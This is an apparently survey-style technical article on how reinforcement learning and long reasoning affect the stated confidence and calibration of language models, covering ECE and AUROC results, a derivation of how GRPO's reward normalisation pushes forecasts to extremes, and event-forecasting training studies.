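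The reasoning models' advantage in AUROC is more robust to the response format than their advantage in ECE. The researchers repeated the factual tests for four pairs of models with two other formats, one using only phrases and one using a plain number. The reasoning model had the higher AUROC in all 16 comparisons but the lower ECE in only 11. With plain numbers on NonambigQA, the reasoning model had no ECE advantage in three of the four pairs.

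The results also depend on how tokens are chosen. The main tests always took the most probable token, but developers often recommend random sampling for reasoning models. With sampling, R1-Distill-Qwen still had the lower ECE, but its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.767, slightly below the 0.769 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

In the main results, the figures for Qwen3's thinking mode match QwQ's to three decimal places on all six datasets, including those for accuracy. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical results, so one set is probably a copying error. The phrase-only test gives separate figures for Qwen3, and thinking mode also did better there. On TriviaQA, it lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. On NonambigQA, it lowered ECE from 0.370 to 0.246 and raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.710.

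### How confidence changes during the reasoning

To find out where the improvement comes from, Yoon and colleagues cut each chain of reasoning at every 10% of its length. At each cut, they made the model give an answer and a confidence based on what it had written so far. They used the factual sets, where stopping early has little effect on accuracy.

The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as they reasoned. The trend was statistically significant for nearly every model and metric, with Qwen3's ECE the main exception. Non-reasoning models showed no consistent trend, and some got worse from start to finish. Adding the word "Wait" to make a reasoning model continue past its natural end did not reliably improve its confidence further.

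The researchers then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked it for an answer and a confidence based on the edited text. In one version, they cut the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. In another, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the text without hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite it without the alternatives and wrong turns that didn't lead to the final answer.

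| Reasoning supplied to the model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and wrong turns | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

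Removing alternatives and wrong turns from the model's reasoning raised TriviaQA ECE almost fourfold, while accuracy stayed at 73%. A plausible explanation is that the model bases its confidence on the text it reads. A rejected alternative is evidence that the answer was in doubt, and the editing removed that evidence. Some of the increase may also have occurred because the model had to judge text that it would not have written.

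Removing hedging phrases, by contrast, raised both ECE and AUROC. On TriviaQA, the model then gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right while those at 65% were generally wrong. The hedges had lowered average confidence without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), an analysis of 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models, also gives reason to doubt the value of hedging. Training for long reasoning made models correct themselves, test hypotheses and admit uncertainty more often. But admitting uncertainty was often unrelated to correctness or associated with wrong answers. The behaviours most closely tied to correct answers, including well-calibrated confidence, were not the ones that training had amplified.

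### Overconfidence in released models

A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary one and still be badly overconfident. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They asked each model for a confidence between 0 and 100 and averaged the results over four wordings of the request.

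The models typically stated confidence above 85%, even for wrong answers. They were well calibrated on older tests such as ARC-Challenge (school science questions), where they got nearly everything right, but poorly calibrated on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SimpleQA (hard factual questions). For every model except Claude, ECE rose almost in step with the error rate across datasets, as it would if confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

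These findings don't contradict Yoon and colleagues, because Mei and colleagues didn't test the models' non-reasoning counterparts. Their only outside comparison is with GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it on human preferences. That model had a much lower ECE on part of MMLU, but OpenAI calculated the figure from token probabilities, so it is a poor comparison for stated confidence.

Their results on deeper reasoning are more of a challenge. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort raised accuracy and lowered ECE on average across all the datasets. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points and ECE fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, however, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more.

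Mei and colleagues also found that, on questions a model got wrong at every level of effort, longer reasoning raised average confidence by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. ECE on these questions equals average confidence, since none of the answers is right. The paper's summary that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning" fits these questions and SimpleQA, but not the overall average. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets also raised overconfidence.

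Asking a model to examine its own reasoning had mixed effects. Mei and colleagues gave a model's first attempt to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly raised average ECE, but a request to look for flaws lowered it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini improved, especially on SimpleQA. Claude got worse, and nearly twice as many of its confidence scores fell between 90% and 95%. Yoon and colleagues found that explicitly assessing confidence contributed little compared with exploring alternatives.

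In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested both reasoning and ordinary models. Across all tests, 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The clearest difference between reasoning and ordinary models came from LifeEval, a test the researchers designed. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. United States life tables supply the true chance, which is also the score for the guess.

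| Model | Type | Average score | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 |
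| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ordinary | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Ordinary | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |

Every reasoning model had a lower ECE than every ordinary one, with averages of 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. Accuracy can't explain the difference, because almost all the models scored between 53% and 55%. The reasoning models' confidence also followed difficulty more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94 between stated and true chances, against 0.48 for the others.

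LifeEval is an unusual test, though, because a model with a rough estimate of how ages at death are distributed can calculate the right confidence. A good result therefore partly reflects arithmetic. The two groups of models also differ in size, age and developer. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

### Long reasoning and the reward

Several results from Yoon and colleagues show that long reasoning can improve stated confidence without reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning into the prompts of three ordinary models, without changing the models themselves. ECE, Brier score and AUROC improved for all three models on both factual datasets. With the examples, GLM-4 matched the ECE of the reasoning model GLM-Z1 on TriviaQA (0.029) and had a lower ECE on NonambigQA (0.126 against 0.209).

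Those gains are relative to a two-step prompt, under which the ordinary models did worse than in the main tests. Compared with the main results, the improvement is smaller, and for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on NonambigQA the AUROC is lower with the examples (0.696) than without them (0.720).

DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen to reason by supervised fine-tuning on responses from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning. Its wins over Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct therefore can't be a direct effect of a correctness reward. The Qwen3 comparison doesn't involve a change of reward either, since it uses the same trained model with and without long reasoning.

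OR1-Preview comes closer to isolating the reward. Its developer, Skywork, made it by applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to R1-Distill-Qwen, using mathematics and programming problems. Yoon and colleagues tested both models but didn't compare them with each other. Their figures allow it, with R1-Distill-Qwen first:

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.7% → 73.8% | 0.042 → 0.052 | 0.782 → 0.795 |
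| NonambigQA | 49.1% → 47.0% | 0.195 → 0.219 | 0.749 → 0.759 |
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | 59.2% → 64.2% | 0.115 → 0.088 | 0.677 → 0.647 |
| SuperGPQA, other subjects | 40.1% → 42.8% | 0.245 → 0.186 | 0.537 → 0.593 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 78.5% → 82.0% | 0.105 → 0.086 | 0.842 → 0.824 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 64.6% → 66.8% | 0.039 → 0.030 | 0.654 → 0.679 |

By these numbers, the reward did not generally harm stated confidence. AUROC rose on four datasets and fell on the two mathematical ones, and Ma and colleagues also found a decline in mathematics. Most of the changes are small. For comparison, when Yoon and colleagues resampled the factual questions, R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC varied with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02.

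The reward can still help indirectly if it leads a model to reason at length and that reasoning improves the model's stated confidence. DeepSeek-R1 learned much of its long reasoning through reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill-Qwen was then trained to imitate it. But this benefit should depend on the model reasoning before it answers, and it may not extend to agreement confidence, which a chain of reasoning can weaken.

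*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) is consistent with this view. It compares supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own responses. The model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but after it finished, its confidence was the most useful of the three for picking out reliable responses. Because the comparison is between training methods, the model's confidence could still have been a better guide before training.

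Comparing released models can't show how much the reward contributes, because their developers change several things at once. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the training of Olmo 3, an open family of models. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and then a variant of GRPO. The ordinary version, Olmo 3 Instruct, started from the fine-tuned reasoning model and also ended with reinforcement learning, so comparing the calibration of Think and Instruct would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

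The training stages before reinforcement learning can change confidence by themselves. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines the public versions of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after each stage of training. The probabilities for the first token of the answer became more concentrated at every stage, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Anyone who compared only the pretrained and final models would attribute all of that change to reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 allows a cleaner test because its developers also released versions in which they applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

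### Runs in which a correctness reward improved AUROC or the Brier score

Two papers from autumn 2026 measure verbalised confidence before and after training with plain correctness rewards. Both propose ways to train calibration directly and use the plain reward as a baseline. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models with GRPO on Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems. They tested the trained models on six mathematics sets and six sets from other areas, including GPQA, HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

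| Starting model | Test sets | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 55.6% → 66.6% | 0.51 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other | 51.4% → 47.2% | 0.65 → 0.55 | 0.34 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | Mathematics | 41.2% → 56.9% | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.54 → 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | Other | 43.5% → 47.6% | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Mathematics | 33.2% → 59.5% | 0.61 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.36 |
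| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Other | 46.0% → 40.5% | 0.61 → 0.52 | 0.43 → 0.53 |

The Brier score improved on mathematics for all three models, but higher accuracy can account for most of the improvement. A model that states 100% for every answer has a Brier score equal to its error rate. The error rate and Brier score both fell by 0.11 for Qwen3-8B and by 0.26 for Llama-8B. AUROC is therefore the better guide here, and it rose only for Qwen3-8B on mathematics.

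*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports a smaller gain from training the same starting model on DeepScaleR problems. Across eight mathematics datasets, AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.732 and the Brier score fell from 0.332 to 0.311, while accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points.

In Ma and colleagues' mathematics run, which also started from Qwen3-8B, the AUROC of verbalised confidence fell instead. Even before training, the three groups' AUROC values for the model ranged from 0.51 to 0.72. Differences in the prompt, the mode of answering or the choice of tests evidently change AUROC at least as much as the reward did in some of these runs.

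*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also tests a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through GRPO. More GRPO on seven tasks raised accuracy and left AUROC at 0.809, which the paper describes as maintained, not improved. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data produced an AUROC of 0.879. The paper nevertheless argues that reinforcement learning causes poor calibration, and it attributes the smaller gap between confidence and accuracy after GRPO to the rise in accuracy.

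Qwen3-8B improved on mathematics but got worse on other subjects. In Lee and Lee's run, accuracy on those subjects fell by 4 percentage points and the Brier score worsened by 0.13, far more than the lost accuracy can explain. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that AUROC over eight general question sets fell from 0.657 to 0.642 and the Brier score worsened from 0.452 to 0.503. Lee and Lee also trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA instead of mathematics. Its Brier score improved from 0.53 to 0.43 on questions like those in training but worsened from 0.48 to 0.60 on the rest.

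## The view that the fault lies in how GRPO normalises rewards

Most of the runs described so far reward a model for giving the right answer. A developer can also reward the probability a model states, for example when it forecasts whether an experiment will succeed. Bereket and Leskovec trained models on such forecasting tasks and found that GRPO made them badly overconfident, while three closely related algorithms did not. They blame the step in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If they are right, removing that step prevents reinforcement learning from harming calibration on these tasks.

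The comparison isolates a cause better than most in this debate, because two of the algorithms differ only in whether they divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. But the explanation applies to forecasting tasks, not to ordinary mathematics training.

### Two experiments with chance events

In both experiments, the model states a probability $c$ that an event will happen. Its reward is the log-likelihood of what actually happened:

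$$R = \ln c \ \text{ if the event happens,} \qquad R = \ln(1-c) \ \text{ if it does not}$$

The reward for a forecast of 0.9 is −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. This reward is a proper scoring rule, so forecasting the true probability gives the highest average reward. ECE here compares the stated probabilities with how often the events happen. AUROC is the chance that an event that happened was given a higher forecast than one that didn't.

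In their first experiment, Bereket and Leskovec simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories and gave each category its own probability of a "yes" answer, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a set of adjustable numbers that determined which of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, was predicted for each category. With this setup, the true probabilities were known, and language and prompting could not affect the result.

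In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real biological experiments. Biologists had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to reduce the activity of one gene at a time and had measured how other genes in the cell responded. The model received the names of the targeted gene and of 15 marker genes that described a cell trait. It stated a probability between 1% and 99% that the intervention would strongly affect the trait. Half of the examples were strong effects, although these were much rarer in the original data. The test interventions were not in the training set.

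| Algorithm | Simulated ECE | Simulated AUROC | CRISPR ECE | CRISPR AUROC | CRISPR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the simulated data, GRPO pushed every forecast to 0.01 if the category's true chance was below 0.5 and to 0.99 if it was above 0.5. The model was therefore 99% confident in the likelier outcome, which happened 75% of the time, giving an ECE of 0.24.

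Accuracy was 75% for all four algorithms because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 0.5. AUROC fell because categories with different true chances, such as 0.55 and 0.95, had the same forecast. Rescaling the forecasts afterwards could lower the ECE, but it couldn't separate these categories again.

Bereket and Leskovec also checked whether clipping could be responsible. On the simulated data, they made ten updates per batch of forecasts, with clipping thresholds of 0.2 and 0.001. The lower threshold makes clipping much more frequent. GRPO's ECE was 0.239 in every setting, and no other algorithm's exceeded 0.008.

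The CRISPR comparison probably overstates the harm a careful developer would see. For the three other algorithms, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which came at step 180. They used the same step for GRPO to see where it would end up, although its validation reward had started to fall early in training. A developer who watched the validation reward would have stopped sooner.

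### How the division favours extreme forecasts

Suppose an event has a true chance $p$ of happening. Let $r_1(c)$ be the reward for a forecast $c$ if the event happens and $r_0(c)$ the reward if it doesn't. All the forecasts in a group concern the same event, so they share the same outcome. Without the division, the expected advantage of a forecast is

$$A(c) = p\,\bigl(r_1(c)-\mu_1\bigr) + (1-p)\,\bigl(r_0(c)-\mu_0\bigr)$$

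where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average rewards under the two outcomes. Because the reward is a proper scoring rule, $A(c)$ is highest at $c = p$.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which depends on the outcome. With $\sigma_1$ for the standard deviation if the event happens and $\sigma_0$ if it doesn't, the expected advantage becomes approximately

$$A_{\text{std}}(c) \approx \frac{p}{\sigma_1}\bigl(r_1(c)-\mu_1\bigr) + \frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\bigl(r_0(c)-\mu_0\bigr)$$

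When the forecasts are mostly above 0.5, their rewards differ little if the event happens and a lot if it doesn't. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which increases the reward for a bold forecast relative to the penalty. As a result, the two outcomes no longer count in proportion to their probabilities.

Take an event with a true chance of 0.7 and a group of four forecasts.

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it does not | Expected advantage, no division | Expected advantage, with division |
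|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.511 | −0.916 | +0.03 | −0.64 |
| 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | **+0.05** | −0.09 |
| 0.8 | −0.223 | −1.609 | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.10 | **+0.44** |

If the event happens, the rewards have a mean of −0.299 and a standard deviation of 0.151. If it doesn't, the mean is −1.508 and the standard deviation is 0.521. The reward for the forecast of 0.9 is therefore 0.194 above the mean in the first case and 0.794 below it in the second. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the forecast's expected advantage is 0.7 × 0.194 − 0.3 × 0.794 = −0.10. With the division, it is 0.7 × 0.194/0.151 − 0.3 × 0.794/0.521 = +0.44.

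Training would favour the correct forecast of 0.7 without the division, but the division makes it favour 0.9 and discourage 0.7. The weights on the two outcomes become 0.7/0.151 = 4.63 and 0.3/0.521 = 0.58. The case where the event happens therefore gets 4.63/(4.63 + 0.58) = 89% of the total weight, so GRPO trains the model as if the event had an 89% chance of happening.

The error then reinforces itself. Suppose training has moved the group to 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The rewards now have a standard deviation of only 0.064 if the event happens, but still 0.521 if it does not. The effective chance therefore rises from 0.89 to 0.95, although the true chance is still 0.7.

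A short formula shows where this leads. If all the forecasts in a group lie close to some value $c$, the ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is approximately $c/(1-c)$, which is the odds of the current forecast. The effective probability $\tilde{p}$ then satisfies

$$\frac{\tilde{p}}{1-\tilde{p}} \approx \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{c}{1-c}$$

A model that correctly forecasts 0.7 gets a target of 0.84. When its forecast reaches 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and at 0.93 it rises to 0.97. If the true chance is below 0.5, the target falls towards 0 in the same way. This matches the simulated experiment, in which every category ended at the extreme on its own side of 0.5.

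Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they estimated the advantages numerically for groups of 1,000 forecasts. When the forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the division caused almost no bias because the rewards varied equally under both outcomes. The bias appeared once the forecasts clustered around the true probability of 0.7 and grew as they moved higher.

They found similar biases with a reward based on the Brier score and suggested that other proper scoring rules would behave the same way. For closely grouped forecasts and smooth scoring rules, this follows from the definition of a proper rule. At $c = p$, a small change in the forecast must gain as much under one outcome as it loses under the other, weighted by the probability of each outcome. This fixes the ratio of the standard deviations at $c/(1-c)$ for every such rule, so switching from the log score to the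 Brier score wouldn't solve the problem.

### Correctness rewards in mathematics

The bias depends on two features of forecasting: the reward changes with the stated probability, and the same question can turn out either way. Ordinary mathematics training has neither feature, because the correct answer is fixed and the reward is 1 or 0 whatever confidence the model states.

In the earlier group of eight responses with three correct, suppose one correct response states 60% confidence and another states 95%. Both have an advantage of +1.29 with the division by the standard deviation and +0.625 without it. The division multiplies every advantage in the group by the same positive number, so it can't favour one stated probability over another. It therefore doesn't explain overconfidence in mathematics training, and Wang, Lou and colleagues saw confidence become less reliable for ranking responses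 even in runs without it.

The derivation also doesn't apply directly when the reward scores a model's confidence in its own answer. Some responses in a group can then be right and others wrong, so they don't share one outcome.

The division does change how much each question influences training. According to Bereket and Leskovec's summary, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the division introduces a bias related to question difficulty. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without this step. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length, which they found pushes models towards longer outputs.

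The difficulty bias can be calculated for a group of eight responses to a question. If four are correct, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 4 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and 8 after. If only one is correct, the totals are 1.75 and 5.29. The division therefore raises the harder question's influence from 44% to 66% of the other's. A very easy question, with seven of eight correct, gains exactly as much.

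The division could still affect calibration indirectly, by changing which problems a model learns most from, but that is no reason to expect overconfidence in particular. The case for Dr. GRPO is about weighting questions fairly in the update, and a developer could accept it without believing that the division harms calibration.

### Forecasts that become flatter or shift

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to events with any number of possible outcomes. If outcome $k$ has a true probability $q_k$, and the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of $\sigma_k$ when that outcome occurs, the division makes training aim at

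$$\tilde{q}_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

leaving out a small constant that GRPO adds to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The target is correct only if all the standard deviations are equal. Subtracting the group's mean reward causes no such distortion. It multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/G$, where $G$ is the group size, and leaves its direction unchanged.

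The distortion doesn't always produce overconfidence. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards have standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The target probabilities are then 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so the second outcome overtakes the first. Ye and colleagues show that the target is at least as sharp as the true distribution if rewards vary less for more likely outcomes. Otherwise the forecast can become flatter or shift from one outcome to another.

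Flattening can also happen with two outcomes, at least for a while. If a model forecasts 0.3 for an event with a true chance of 0.7, the formula for closely grouped forecasts gives a target of 0.5, which is too cautious. But the target rises with the forecast and eventually passes 0.7, so the process usually ends in overconfidence for yes/no events.

The proof assumes a very large group in which every response has seen the same evidence, whereas in actual training each response ran its own searches. It also covers only a single update, so it shows what the division encourages at that moment, and only experiments can show where a full training run ends.

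*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines rewards that include a bonus for diverse answers. The division moves the point where training should settle from 0.875 to 0.686 with groups of four, and from 0.792 to 0.713 with groups of eight. Trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of these predictions. The result shows that the division can change what models learn from a reward in ways that vary with group size, although the task was not forecasting.

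### Forecasters trained on real events

Forecasting real events is a practical test because the forecaster has to express uncertainty. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments had so far combined off-the-shelf models with tools for gathering information, apparently without training the models to forecast. Several research groups have instead trained models on the outcomes of past events, and they generally leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

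Two of these projects compared training with and without the division. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The reward was the negative Brier score. One run used standard GRPO, and another used the same settings but left out the division.

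In the standard run, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. A high share doesn't by itself prove overconfidence, because some events are almost certain. But a forecast of exactly 0 is hard to defend for something that could happen. The standard model forecast 0 for whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, after reasoning that this was improbable.

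Removing the division reduced stability. Some of the modified model's responses switched between English and Chinese or broke into meaningless fragments. The researchers added penalties for such text and trained on about 100,000 more questions, which reduced the problem. In that run, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the two extreme ranges.

Ye and colleagues ran a larger comparison with GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that could search a news archive, read articles and run calculations. It trained on 1,028 Polymarket events, making forecasts on several dates before each event was settled. They trained four versions, using a Brier reward and a log reward, each with and without the division, and tested them on events from March to May 2026.

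| Reward | Division | Unusable forecasts, of 3,188 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 121 | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier | No | 3 | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Log | Yes | 10 | 0.779 | −2.127 |
| Log | No | 13 | 0.687 | −1.542 |

The Brier score here adds the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. The log score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and higher is better. Both scores were clearly worse with the division, under either reward.

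With the Brier reward, some of that difference comes from unusable output. Each unusable forecast receives the worst possible score, 2, and the 121 of them add about 0.08 to the average. Excluding each model's unusable forecasts gives Brier scores of about 0.71 with the division and 0.67 without it, which halves the gap. With the log reward, unusable forecasts were rare in both runs, so the gap of 0.09 comes almost entirely from the probabilities themselves.

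Ye and colleagues split the Brier score into its components to separate calibration from the ability to distinguish outcomes, using only forecasts for which both models gave usable probabilities. Most of the damage was to calibration. The models trained with the division were more confident, but the accuracy of their top choice did not differ significantly. In theory the division can also make forecasts less confident, but in these runs it made them overconfident, as Bereket and Leskovec would predict.

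Several groups also measured calibration before and after training without the division. The first row below comes from the larger Polymarket run with text penalties. The other two come from *Future-as-Label*, in which Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a log reward to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles.

| Model | Test questions | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
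| 14B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.089 → 0.054 | 0.215 → 0.192 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.218 → 0.104 | 0.247 → 0.179 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 generated from news | 0.173 → 0.060 | 0.243 → 0.198 |

All three Brier scores use the ordinary yes/no scale, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Before training, Qwen3-32B did barely better than that. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model slightly raised ECE on both test sets. Training on outcomes roughly halved ECE on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and cut it by about two-thirds on the generated questions.

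These results show that GRPO without the division can improve calibration when the reward is a proper scoring rule. They don't show how much removing the division contributed, because neither Qwen3-32B result has a matching run with the division. The Polymarket project compared training with and without the division on 10,000 questions, but the calibrated model in the table also had more data and the text penalties.

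Better probabilities also account for most of the improvement in the full version of AlphaBet, the system that Ye and colleagues built without the division. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. When they gave the original and trained models the same articles and asked for forecasts without further searching, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. When they kept the forecasting model fixed and replaced the original model's articles with those the trained model had found, the score fell by only 0.011 to 0.016.

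Leaving out the division isn't enough if the reward ignores confidence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 open-ended questions about news events, such as who would become a country's next prime minister. They omitted the division from GRPO and described this as a way to keep updates stable when rewards vary little, not as a remedy for overconfidence.

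They compared a reward for correctness alone with rewards that also included a Brier score for the stated confidence. In their version of the score, higher is better, and a model that always states 0% confidence gets 0. The model trained on correctness alone scored below 0, so it would have done better by always stating 0% confidence. If that run followed the same recipe, the division can't have caused its poor calibration.

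With the combined reward for correctness and confidence, calibration improved on the forecasting questions and also on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which are not about future events. Results were mixed when Ye and colleagues reproduced the training method with GLM-4.5-Air. The Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX, a set of forecasting questions, but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their main test. One likely reason is that the model had trained on articles supplied in advance. When it had to find its own evidence, it made fewer tool calls, including searches, than the untrained model (8.3 per forecast against 12.4).

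## Whether a lower calibration error means better calibration

Damani et al. and Ma et al. both report that average ECE fell on the kind of questions used in training, yet both conclude that rewarding only correctness harms calibration. These can both be true because ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence. A model that gets more answers right can lower its ECE without becoming better at judging which answers are right.

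### How accuracy enters the error

Suppose a model is overconfident in every bin. The absolute value in the definition of ECE then makes no difference, and the sum over bins reduces to two averages over all the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \bar{c} - a$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is average confidence and $a$ is accuracy. If the model is still overconfident in every bin after training, the change in ECE is

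$$\Delta\text{ECE} = \Delta\bar{c} - \Delta a$$

ECE therefore falls whenever accuracy rises by more than average confidence. If some bins are underconfident, adding accuracy to ECE gives only an upper limit on average confidence.

Confidence can't exceed 1, which limits how far ECE can rise. If a model's average confidence is 0.93, training can raise it by at most 0.07. If the model is overconfident throughout, any accuracy gain of more than 7 points must therefore lower its ECE, even if its confidence rises to 1 on every answer.

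The Brier score has a similar weakness. For a model that always states 100% confidence, both the Brier score and ECE equal the error rate. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) notes that this happens for a method that outputs only true-or-false predictions, and warns against treating either metric as a measure of calibration in that case. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) likewise finds that more accurate models "mechanically appear better calibrated" under raw ECE, even when they are highly overconfident.

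### Opposite results from the same rise in confidence

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B with a plain correctness reward, once on HotpotQA and once on problems from Big-Math. The table shows the model's verbalised confidence before and after training. The paper doesn't report average confidence, so one column gives an estimate, calculated by adding accuracy to ECE.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
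|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Big-Math | Three mathematics sets | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.95 → 0.99 | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Big-Math | Five unfamiliar sets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 1.02 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

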